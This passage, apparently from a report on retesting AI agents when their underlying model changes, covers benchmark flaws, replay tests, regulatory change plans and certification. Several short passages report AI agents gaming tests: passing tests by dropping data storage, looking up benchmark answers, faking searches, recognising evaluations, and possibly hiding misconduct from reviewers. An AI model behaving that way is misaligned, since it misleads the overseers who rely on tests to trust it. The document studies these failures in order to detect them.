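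Business software has the same weakness. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. Nobody had written down that the database must keep users' data, and the test data was more predictable than real data would be. Lorica treats these as separate gaps, and fixing one might not have fixed the other.

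A retailer closes much of this gap if it scores replays from a payment record that the agent cannot edit. Staff should read some of the successful runs as well as the failures. Any run in which they find cheating should count as a failure, and the retailer should report the number of such runs separately. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts in tests may also take them with customers. The fake searches in ChatGPT were one such shortcut, and they happened in ordinary use.

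This works only on cheating that someone detects. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because those models might have learned to hide it.

### Tests with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare models. Three experts had reviewed each problem before release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of the 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The rest of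 the faulty problems had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI examined, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so by then the test could hardly separate the leading models.

Other errors raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which means it had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

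OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions.

A retailer's own refund logs have an advantage here. They are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them, provided the retailer's contract forbids the vendor to do so. An agent's answers can still be wrong, though. *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a healthcare agent that was asked about hospital readmissions. The agent counted the wrong group of patients, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started a year too early. It passed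 the automated test because its query ran and the number looked plausible. A human reviewer found all three mistakes.

OpenAI's audit would not have found many tests that accept bad work, because it covered problems that a model often failed. That made it better at finding tests that reject correct work. The retailer should therefore also recheck a random sample of about 300 passes. If all of them are correct, that is enough to show an error rate below about 1%.

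### Replay suites that wear out

Suppose the retailer's staff try ten versions of a prompt on the same 1,000 refund cases and keep the one that scores best. If all ten are equally good and any two differ on 55 cases, as the old and new versions did in the earlier replay example, luck alone will make the winner look about 0.8 points better than it is. That is most of the 1-point loss the retailer was willing to accept. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that test cases used to choose a version no longer serve only to measure it. The paper recommends repeatedly dividing the cases into one part for choosing and another for measuring.

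This problem also grows with each update. After each replay, staff study the regressions and write new instructions to prevent them. By the third or fourth update, the prompts may fit the suite better than they fit live complaints, even if nobody meant to cheat.

Machine-learning research suggests that reusing tests often does only modest damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote fresh versions of popular tests. Models scored lower on the fresh versions, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling developers only whether a version passed, which gives them much less to tune towards. It also tightens the statistical test to account for all the earlier decisions that the same cases could have influenced.

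Retailers should be careful about relying on this reassurance, because most of it comes from tests with a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that reusing a test safely can require far more cases when it scores several things at once and developers can choose how to weight them. A refund test suite, for example, might score accuracy, tone, speed and cost.

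Cases also go out of date even if nobody reuses them. If the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, some refunds that were correct last year become errors. Customers change too. Within a single GPT-5 release, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between releases, although Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI was adjusting other settings at the same time. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still useful for their forecasts, but the average error rose to a factor of 2.44, from 1.75 with recent conversations.

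After each update, the retailer can move every case staff have studied into the set it uses to adjust prompts, and fill the hidden set with recent refunds. It should keep the rare, harmful cases longer because they are hard to replace, but update their correct answers whenever the policy changes.

### Signs that a requalification misled

Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey by a company that sells monitoring software, found that 52% of the engineers who build agents discover problems through customer complaints. More than a third of these engineers could not switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

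**Staff override the agent more often.** If the tests suggested a 4% error rate, staff should correct about 40 of the next 1,000 decisions they check, and chance would rarely take that above 52. A higher count calls for an investigation, as long as staff are checking in the same way as before. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey by the communications company Sinch in which 74% of companies had withdrawn a customer-service agent, including 81% of those with the most mature safeguards. Sinch attributes the higher figure to those companies noticing failures sooner. A retailer that doubles its checks after an update will also find more errors, so it should compare corrections per decision checked.

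If the agent uses a tool that it never used in the replay, or uses familiar tools in a new order, the test did not cover that behavior. TechRadar's *Why a platform-based approach matters for production readiness*, written by a software vendor's technology chief, adds two other problems, repeated database lookups and unexpectedly high computing costs. Both can occur while the agent's answers are still correct.

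An agent may do better on planted cases than on real ones. Suppose it gets 3 of 300 planted complaints wrong and 15 of 300 real ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance. The planted cases may be too easy, or the agent may recognise them as tests. The retailer should replay the 15 failures several times. If the agent fails again, the test suite lacked such cases and should include them. If it now succeeds consistently, the replay probably differs from live work in some way that matters, such as a faster database or a clue that the case is a test.

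A retailer that can see the model's reasoning can also compare how often the model mentions being tested in requalification tests and in live use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a model called Beam make this comparison with their safety tests. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that the tests look artificial. A similar rate is less informative, because the model may recognise the tests without mentioning them.

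### Where only live evidence will do

Better tests can largely fix wrong answers and worn-out suites, though this takes staff time. They can also catch most score exploitation when the right outcome appears in a payment record. They help less with faults that leave no record, such as a polite explanation that persuades a customer to drop a valid claim. Someone has to find those by reading real conversations or asking the customers.

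Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. Replaying real complaints makes it less likely to distort the result, but the retailer can't tell how much distortion remains until it compares the replay with live decisions. Customers' reactions, new kinds of fraud and very rare failures will still appear only in live work. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and a retailer's suite is far smaller.

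Passing the replay is therefore a good reason to start a staged release, but it isn't enough on its own to justify letting the new model pay refunds without review.

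## Certificates that permit changes agreed in advance

Someone still has to decide whether the test results are good enough for the new model to take over. If an outside body makes that decision at every update, the vendor may retire the old model before it decides. Under the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, for example, a new model usually requires a new application. In other schemes, the applicant and the approving body agree in advance which changes are allowed and which tests each change must pass, and the approval continues after any change that stays within the agreement.

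### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they can go on sale, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. That is awkward for AI software, which its maker may want to retrain several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker apply once for the device and for a list of later changes. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) described an earlier version of the FDA's guidance on these plans. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has three parts for the maker to complete:

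- **The planned modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software to read scans from another brand of scanner.
- **The modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. The protocol includes the pass marks.
- **The impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers what could happen if several changes are combined.

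The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then release a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version passes.

Suppose a company makes a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes dangerous. Its plan might allow it to release a version retrained to reduce false alarms, as long as that version catches at least as many real emergencies as the old one. The company could not use the plan to add a feature that predicts emergencies an hour ahead, because nobody agreed how to test such predictions.

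A maker cannot use a plan to change what a device is for, and will usually have to go back to the FDA to rewrite the plan itself. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

A 2022 US law gives these plans their legal basis and guards against gradual decline. Makers often get a device onto the market by showing it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one changed since under the plan. The retailer's fixed reference point for accuracy also guards against gradual decline.

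Caption Guidance, an authorised device with such a plan, helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. The software gives instructions for moving the probe and assesses whether an image is good enough to use. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the current guidance existed, and later highlighted its use of a change control plan. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol with the measures, pass marks and methods of analysis for testing future changes. The protocol must also identify how large a change can be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

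### The EU AI Act's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

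Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider settled the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

This second rule suits software that learns from its own cases better than an agent whose model is fixed until the vendor releases another. A provider planning for model replacements would therefore have to rely mainly on the general definition in Article 3(23), which does not mention learning. The level of detail the plan needs is uncertain. A sentence such as "we will move to later versions of this model" covers the replacement but none of its effects. A cautious provider would add the tests and pass marks, as the FDA expects.

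For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so it could write a very broad plan that no outside body would have to approve first.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decides who gets credit could be.

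### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures them. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements. AIUC tests the agent, auditors it has accredited examine the controls of the company seeking certification, and AIUC issues the certificate.

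When the model changes, the company's own staff have to act first. The standard requires a company to list the changes that need formal approval, including a change of model, and to name a person responsible for each. The company must test a listed change before deployment, and the person responsible must sign it off. These requirements don't include a new certificate or an immediate outside test.

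Outside testers return at least every three months. They check whether the agent gives harmful or invented answers, acts outside its job or misuses its tools. AIUC's examples of tool misuse are attempting an unauthorised refund and calling the wrong payment tool. The testers try to provoke such actions, while the auditors look for evidence of controls such as transaction limits and logs of each call.

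AIUC-1 therefore certifies a particular agent, but much of the evidence concerns the company's procedures. ISO 42001, by contrast, is an international standard that covers only how an organisation manages its AI. An ISO 42001 certificate remains valid after a model update because it does not depend on how the model behaves. For the same reason, it does little to justify letting the new model pay refunds.

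Three months is a long time between outside tests. If the agent vendor switches models the day after a test, the new model could work for almost three months before an outsider examines it. A model that lasted only eight weeks, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did, would have a 38% chance of never getting an outside test, if its release date were unrelated to the testing schedule.

The company's own approval is supposed to cover that gap, so it matters which changes the company counts as material. The standard gives the choice of model and a 10% change in test performance as examples. A refund agent whose accuracy fell from 96% to 87% would stay just inside that 10% limit, but at 200 refunds a day it would make 26 mistakes instead of eight. The retailer's 1-point margin is much stricter. The quarterly tests might also miss this decline because they concentrate on dangerous behaviour, but a company can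 add ordinary refund errors to the risks it asks the testers to examine.

In its advice to the Board, AIUC goes further than its own standard. It lists a new model, model version or provider among the changes that should trigger a reassessment. It generally prefers to retest only what the change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. It also suggests that an assurance record could show the system's current status, such as "restricted", "suspended" or "due for reassessment". A certificate with a live status would be more useful than one that only shows a date, because a model switch could immediately mark the refund agent as due for reassessment and return its larger payments to staff.

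### How much weight an AIUC-1 certificate deserves

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and in what setting. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should find out which model versions the audit covered and ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent. A buyer comparing two certified agents therefore needs to know the versions of both the standard and the model.

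Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and also sells the insurance. According to an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, AIUC's team also helps applicants fix the gaps it finds before testing. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because they insure the agents they certify. That argument is reasonable for losses that lead to insurance claims, but weaker when an agent wrongly refuses a customer a $30 refund, since few people would pursue a claim over that. AIUC itself tells the Board that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

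According to Carrington, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework has no working certification programme. Since June 2026, however, the Alliance has let companies on its STAR Registry, a public register of the security controls of cloud and AI services, display AIUC's AIUC-1 mark if they hold the certificate (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance describes the underlying checks as quarterly red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks, and an annual review of controls. Because this testing is regular but not continuous, a buyer cannot tell from the mark whether the agent still runs the model that the testers last attacked.

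### Why a general-purpose model is harder to plan for

The maker of Caption Guidance develops its own software, so it can tell the FDA what an update will change and then make only those changes. A retailer cannot make such a promise about GPT or Gemini, because the model vendor decides what goes into the next version. An agent vendor that builds on the model has no more control than the retailer does. *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a set of guidelines from FINOS, a finance-industry software foundation, notes that updates may involve retraining, fine-tuning or a different architecture.

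This lack of control removes the first of an FDA plan's two protections, which are limits on the change and tests of the result. A plan for the refund agent can set the tests and pass marks, but it can describe the change only by a name, such as "the next GPT model". GPT-5.6 Sol would have fitted that description, although Toloka found that it succeeded less often than GPT-5.5 on business tasks.

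The plan can restore some of the missing protection by limiting how much the agent's behaviour may change. Suppose the old version repeats an identical tool call in 19% of runs, and the plan allows up to 25%. If the new version does so in 28% of runs, the decision goes back to whoever approved the plan, even if the agent's accuracy is fine. The repeated calls may be harmless lookups, but the people who agreed the tests expected an agent that worked much like the old one, and they should check whether the tests still suit the new version. The retailer could set similar limits on how often the agent refuses a refund and on how many records it changes per case.

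The plan should also limit the number of attempts. Under the replay rule described earlier, a version that is exactly 1 point worse than the old one, and so should fail, has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the retailer tried ten such versions or prompts, each on fresh cases, the chance of at least one passing would be about 22%. A plan might therefore allow two attempts and require a record of both. After a second failure, someone other than the project team would decide what to do next.

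### A plan for the refund agent

The retailer would follow the FDA's three parts, starting with a description of the change. The agent may move to a new version from the same model family if its tools, refund policy and payment limits stay the same. The retailer may edit the prompt to suit the new model, as long as the final test uses the edited prompt.

The protocol would then require a replay of 4,320 past refunds with a 1-point margin and no forbidden actions, followed by the 37-day staged trial. It would name the person who can stop the trial and specify what the agent may do if the old model becomes unavailable before the new one passes.

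The retailer's impact assessment would list what a new version might do wrong and what would limit the damage. The gateway's original-card rule already prevents payments to strangers. Duplicate refunds are still possible, so the replay needs cases designed to trigger them. Wrong refusals cost the retailer nothing directly, which is a reason to have staff check a sample of refusals.

| Change | Covered? | Reason |
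|---|---|---|
| New version in the same family | Yes, if it passes | The tests cover the whole job |
| Prompt edited for the new version | Yes, if the final test includes it | The tested agent is the one that goes live |
| Model from another family | No | The tests and monitoring may rely on the old family's habits |
| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | No | The agent could do new kinds of harm, and no past cases test for them |
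| Higher payment limit | No | Each mistake could cost more than the plan assumed |
| Replacement without notice | No | The retailer cannot test it before it starts work |

Excluding other model families is debatable, because the tests might protect the retailer regardless of who made the model, and Casey and colleagues found their best replacements outside the old family. But tests and monitors often depend on how the old model works, so someone should review the plan before the retailer uses it on a new family. This review should take much less work than writing a new plan, because the past cases and their correct answers remain useful.

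If the retailer detects that the model was replaced without notice, it has to suspend the agent's permission to pay immediately. The retailer can then run the agreed tests on the new model while staff approve refunds. A plan like this works best with a pinned model and a guaranteed notice period.

The plan removes the wait for approval but little of the testing. Suppose an outside certifier needs six weeks to review a new model's results. With the 37-day trial, the process takes 79 days, 19 more than Anthropic's minimum notice of 60. If the certifier has already approved the plan, the trial fits within the notice period.

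The certifier should still renew the plan about once a year, because policies change and old test cases become less useful. For a retailer that changes its model once a year, each approval would cover only one update, so the benefit would mostly be getting approval in advance. An agent vendor that moves hundreds of customers to a new model three times a year would gain more, because one approved plan could replace three separate reviews. Each customer would still have to test the agent with its own tools and refund policy.

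## What vendors, deployers and third parties can each test, and at what cost

When a thousand retailers move to the same new model, many of their tests will be duplicates. They all need to know whether the model tends to repeat payments or obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message, so someone could run those tests once for everybody. Each retailer would then only need to test what is specific to it, such as how the model handles its rule on bundles. However, the companies best placed to run the shared tests have reasons to want the model to pass.

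*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes the companies that supply models, those that build prompts and tools around them, those that put the result to work, and the people who oversee it. It argues that none of them has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risks. For model updates, the gaps look roughly like this:

| Party | What it knows | What it can't see | What it gains or loses |
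|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | What it changed, and when | Each customer's tools, rules and past cases | Gains if customers switch quickly |
| Agent vendor | The harness, and often many customers' cases | What changed inside the model | Saves money by moving all its customers at once |
| Deployer | Its own tasks, rules and past mistakes | Changes inside the model, and sometimes its own agent's logs | Bears much of the harm, and pays for its own tests |
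| Third party | How different models do on the same tests | Local cases, and whatever the vendors withhold | Depends on who pays it |

### Model vendors

One test by the model vendor could serve every customer, and only the vendor knows what it changed. Facchini (2026) argues in *Auditing a Moving Target* that the vendor should be responsible for the model and its name, and the deployer for relying on a test result that describes the model on one date. Facchini also wants every response to identify the model version that produced it.

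Some test results could still hold after a model update. Over 13 months, Facchini sent 248,400 requests asking models from several vendors to assess startup pitches from founders who differed only in name and university. In all 16 runs, the models favoured founders from elite universities. A vendor that found such a bias in one model could reasonably expect it in the next.

The size and form of the bias did change, though. Among the founders that DeepSeek's older model chose to fund, those from elite universities received €30,435 more on average. With its successor, this gap fell to €9,403, but the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A common test that measured only the amounts would have shown an improvement. For a refund agent, the tests should cover both how much it pays and whom it refuses.

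The best objection to relying on model vendors is that they gain from calling a change small, because customers then switch sooner and the vendor can free the computers that run the old model. Boeing had a similar reason to play down what was new in the 737 MAX. Even a scrupulous vendor can't test work it never sees, such as setting prices for a shop whose price list it doesn't have. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester says a pricing agent might interpret the same prompt differently with a new model, cut a price and sell 10,000 items before anyone notices.

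### Agent vendors

Agent vendors can test the new model in the harness their customers use. Casey and colleagues report that forced model changes come roughly every 12 months and affect every product built on the retiring model. Their question-answering system serves contact centres at dozens of companies, so one careful migration test can replace much of the work that each company would otherwise do.

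Kimberly Bloomston, the product and technology chief at 6sense, which sells software to sales teams, told IT Brew that the company evaluates each new agent in seven areas. She said the same tests turn a model swap "from a leap of faith into a regression test".

An agent vendor's average score can hide a large drop for one customer. Suppose a vendor tests 100 cases from each of 50 customers, and the new model does 30 points worse on one customer's cases and the same on everyone else's. The average falls by only 0.6 points, which would probably go unnoticed. The vendor should give each customer the result for its own cases.

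Agent vendors also usually pay for the model, so they may favour a cheaper one. Their customers can find it hard to leave, and Bloomston lists evaluation history among the hardest things to move when switching vendors. A retailer should keep its own copy of its past cases and their correct outcomes, or it may lose them when it switches.

### Deployers

The deployer decides to let the agent pay refunds and knows what a mistake costs, so there is a strong argument that it should prove the agent is ready. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, tells engineering teams to treat a change of model as a full software release and to retest every step that uses the model. A single customer question may go through a safety check, a classifier, a search and a final reply, and a new model could change any of them. The IT leaders Murphy interviewed for *Rein in AI agents and retest when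 models change, IT leaders warn* (2026) also want companies to retest.

Many deployers lack the means to test their agents. In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds said they had to answer for AI systems they couldn't realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected to run. IBM sells products for managing AI, so it has an interest in such findings.

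Another survey suggests that many companies couldn't list the agents an update affects. *The hidden risk of AI agents*, a Gulf News article whose author commissioned the survey, reports that only 34% of more than 800 compliance and IT leaders said their organisation keeps a formal inventory of its AI models. Vendor warnings may not help much either. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research showing that programmers often ignore notices that a software library will drop a function they use.

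The problem is worst where people without technical training build their own agents. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* points out that these people may have no access to their agent's logs, its permission history or a list of what it depends on. They know their legal or purchasing work well but have little reason to learn how to keep software reliable.

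The paper proposes that they describe the job in their own terms, with a named owner and some examples of good results. Software then turns this into a "readiness contract", a set of checks that it runs on a schedule and after changes such as a model update. For an agent that extracts data from technical documents, the checks would cover five conditions:

- The agent can reach its source documents.
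- Sample searches return current and relevant material.
- Its tools work and return the expected fields.
- Its output has the required structure.
- Someone owns the agent and knows whom to alert.

A prototype reached the expected finding in all six test scenarios. The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings, so the result shows that the idea can work, but not how many real faults it would catch. A refund agent could meet all five conditions and still pay invalid claims. It would also need test cases with correct answers, but the people who know those answers usually don't have time to write them down.

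### Third parties

An outside tester doesn't gain from a quick switch to a new model, and it can put many vendors' models through the same tests. Feng and colleagues, who want an outside body to issue their autonomy certificates, suggest measuring how much supervision an agent needs. The tester first runs a set of tasks without human help, then adds more help in each round until the agent reaches a target score. This can take up to five rounds, so repeating it for every update is expensive. If the new version needs approvals where the old one needed none, the retailer should restore them.

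*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) is an example of shared testing. It ran nine models on nine sets of tasks with a standard harness, for a total of 21,730 runs. An AI-assisted review of the logs found agents that misused credit cards while booking flights and others that searched for the test online instead of solving it. Kapoor and Stroebl also published the logs so that other people can check their conclusions.

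A tester from outside the company can still lack independence in important ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves. If the auditor's agent runs on the same model family as the agent it examines, the same trick may fool both. The paper grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the two sides share, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the audit's overall grade.

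They then calculate how likely different audits are to catch and report a fault that the audited agent missed. For a hidden instruction that makes an agent suppress a warning, they get these figures:

| Auditor | Auditor's AI tools | Fault caught and reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family as the agent | 5.9% |
| External firm, paid by the audited company | Same model family as the agent | 8.9% |
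| Internal team | No AI components in common with the agent | 51.6% |
| External firm, paid by the audited company | No AI components in common with the agent | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | No AI components in common with the agent | 85.9% |

These results follow from assumed values, not measurements. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and that 90% of the faults missed by a same-family auditor are missed for a reason the auditor shares with the agent. With those values, changing the auditor's tools helps far more than changing who employs the auditor. That seems plausible for faults that a whole model family misses, but a person who checks the payment record by hand avoids most of the problem whatever model the agent uses.

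The main objection to giving third parties most of the work is that they would be too slow and know too little. They lack the retailer's past complaints and may lack the vendor's cooperation. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the technology grade at 1 when anyone withholds details of the models involved, which at least makes the secrecy visible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of the leading AI developers, calls for giving auditors deep, secure and timely access, and has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit.

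### What shared tests could save

Suppose 1,000 deployers adopt the same new model, and each tests it on 2,000 cases at $1 a case. Together they spend $2 million. If 1,400 of the cases are the same for everyone, one tester can run those for $1,400. Each deployer then runs only its own 600, which costs $600,000 in total. The total falls to $601,400, a saving of about 70%.

This assumes that the results transfer between harnesses. If they don't, someone has to run the shared cases on each harness. With c as the cost per case, h as the number of harnesses, S as the number of shared cases, N as the number of deployers and T as the number of cases each deployer needs:

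total cost = c × (h × S + N × (T − S))

The example also assumes that the deployers trust the common tester. Anyone who doesn't will run the shared cases again.

| Who runs the shared cases | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Every deployer | $2,000,000 |
| One tester, once | $601,400 |
| One tester, on each of 100 harnesses | $740,000 |
| One tester, once, but 300 deployers don't trust the results and repeat them | $1,021,400 |

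Testing on 100 harnesses adds surprisingly little to the total cost, which is a good reason to involve agent vendors. If 100 vendors each ran the shared cases on their own harness, nobody would have to assume that results from one harness predict results on another. Sharing the results saves money unless every deployer has built a harness so different that no one else's results apply. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a portable format for evaluating agents, which could make it easier to run the same cases on many harnesses, though the results could still differ.

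Costs rise if deployers don't trust the shared test results. If 300 deployers repeat the tests, they spend $420,000 in total, or $1,400 each. Paying an independent body even $50,000 to verify the shared tests would save money overall if it persuaded at least 36 deployers not to repeat them.

A dollar a case is a reasonable round figure. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. One pass through the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). The cost of a run depends on the task, the harness and the model, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Bhardwaj's figure for a customer-support agent was only 15 cents. A different price per case would change the total cost but not the 70%.

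Staff time can cost as much as computing. If an employee earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to work out the right answer to a past case, that adds another dollar per case. The 600 local cases would take 20 hours, but the retailer can reuse most of the answers at the next update if its refund policy stays the same.

The saving could determine whether small deployers test at all. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* estimates that evaluation can easily consume 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running its models. At that rate, a deployer that spends $6,000 a year on running its models would have $600 to $900 for testing. That would just about cover its $601 share of the common scheme once a year, but not a $2,000 replay.

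Each deployer also learns less about its own work under the cheaper scheme. Suppose the two versions' results differ on 5.5% of cases, as in the earlier replay example. With 2,000 local cases, an equally good new version has an 80% chance of passing if the retailer allows a loss of 1.5 points. With 600, the retailer would have to allow 2.7 points for the same chance. The shared cases make up for the smaller local sample only if they resemble the retailer's work. A retailer with enough past refunds could spend the $1,399 it saves on more local cases and get the shared results at almost no extra cost.

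### A layered division of the work

These strengths and weaknesses suggest giving each party the tests that nobody else can do as well:

| Layer | Who does it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Model vendor | A dated list of changes, and the exact version in every response |
| Common tests | Model vendor, then agent vendors on their own harnesses | Behaviour that matters to most customers, such as repeated actions and hidden instructions |
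| Independent check | Third party | Hidden cases, and a sample of the vendors' results |
| Local replay and staged release | Deployer, with help from its agent vendor | The deployer's own rules, tools, past mistakes and live customers |

The list of changes has to cover more than the model's weights. Facchini found that Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Such a filter could block a refund conversation that the old setup handled, so a deployer needs to know about it.

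Vendors should report the results for each behaviour, how many cases they ran in the common tests, and which cases they left out. If a vendor discards every run in which a tool failed, for example, its results won't show how the model behaves when the order database is down.

The third party would not have to repeat all of the vendor's tests. Suppose it keeps 200 of the 1,400 shared cases secret and the vendor runs the other 1,200. The vendor reports 99% correct, but the third party finds 12 errors in the hidden 200, where about two would be expected at that rate. If the two sets are equally difficult, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the vendor trained the model on cases like the published ones, or scored its own work too leniently.

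Third parties also need to test their own tools. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes practitioners who used AI agents to look for faults in other AI systems. They wanted to know whether the agents tried current kinds of attack, whether their suggestions had become repetitive, and how reliably they recognised faults. The study recommends recording these agents' versions and testing the agents periodically. Otherwise, if an auditor finds fewer faults this year, nobody can tell whether the agent under test improved or the auditor's own model got worse.

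The deployer would use the shared results to rule out models and choose which cases to test locally. A bad shared result can be enough to reject a model, but a good one shouldn't restore any agent's permission to make payments. Facchini advises deployers to record the version that answered each request and the exact prompt and scoring rules, so they can later tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

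Someone at the deployer also has to act on the result. Saviynt, which sells software for managing access rights, asks in *From Periodic Reviews to Continuous Trust* whether a manager, an automatic rule or both should decide when an agent no longer deserves its permissions. For the refund agent, shyanming's rule would work. It makes demotion automatic but has a named person decide every promotion. The vendors and the third party can supply evidence for that decision, but they don't know how much the retailer can afford to lose.

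### Where the layers fail

If a small deployer's agent handles two tasks each working day, it produces only about 500 cases a year, fewer than the 600 in the example, and the deployer may have nobody to check them. Large companies can also lack people to check cases, and they have many more agents. Kjell Carlsson of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that many IT staff are overwhelmed, and the article describes companies with thousands or even tens of thousands of agents. If a company replayed 600 cases for each of 1,000 agents at two minutes a case, the checking would take 20,000 hours, or ten people for a year.

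Such a company should probably replay only the agents that could do serious harm without approval. For the rest, a person can keep approving important actions, or the platform staff use to build agents can run basic readiness checks automatically. A small shop that buys a finished agent will depend mostly on its vendor's tests. It can also test the agent on 50 of its own cases, but even passing all 50 would prove little, so it should keep the agent's payment limit low.

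If all 1,000 deployers rely on the same 1,400 cases, a fault that those cases miss can reach all of them in the same week. If they test separately, one of them is more likely to find the fault and warn the others. The third party could reduce this risk by replacing some of the hidden cases after each update with recent failures that deployers report. Deployers would have to disclose these failures to an outsider, and many will want to remove customers' details first.

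The tests begin only when the vendor announces a change, so nobody would know to run them after an unannounced one. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 twice under the same dated name, a year apart. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and the overall pattern of bias differed significantly. OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the same model's output, but none of the documents Facchini examined records a change that would explain the difference.

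A third party could watch for such changes for all 1,000 deployers. Running 50 fresh cases a day at $1 each would cost $18,250 a year, or about $18 per deployer. Over a week, a drop in accuracy from 96% to 90% would raise the expected number of errors from 14 to 35, which would be noticeable. A drop to 95% would add only three or four errors, too few to distinguish from chance.

Even a third party's tests might miss what one customer experiences, because the same model can have different default settings on different platforms. A retailer that uses the model through another cloud service could get a revision that the third party's account never receives. The retailer's staff would then have to notice the change when they review a sample of refunds.

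## How contracts, standards and laws assign the work today

No rule requires vendors, deployers and third parties to share the work this way. When a retailer's ordinary refund agent gets a new model in late 2026, the retailer bears most of the cost of the agent's mistakes, but the main AI rules don't require anyone to test the agent on the new model first. Vendors' contracts leave that testing to the retailer. Most of the newer laws apply either to companies that train large models or to a list of high-risk uses, and a retailer that uses an agent for refunds usually fits neither category.

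### What model vendors promise

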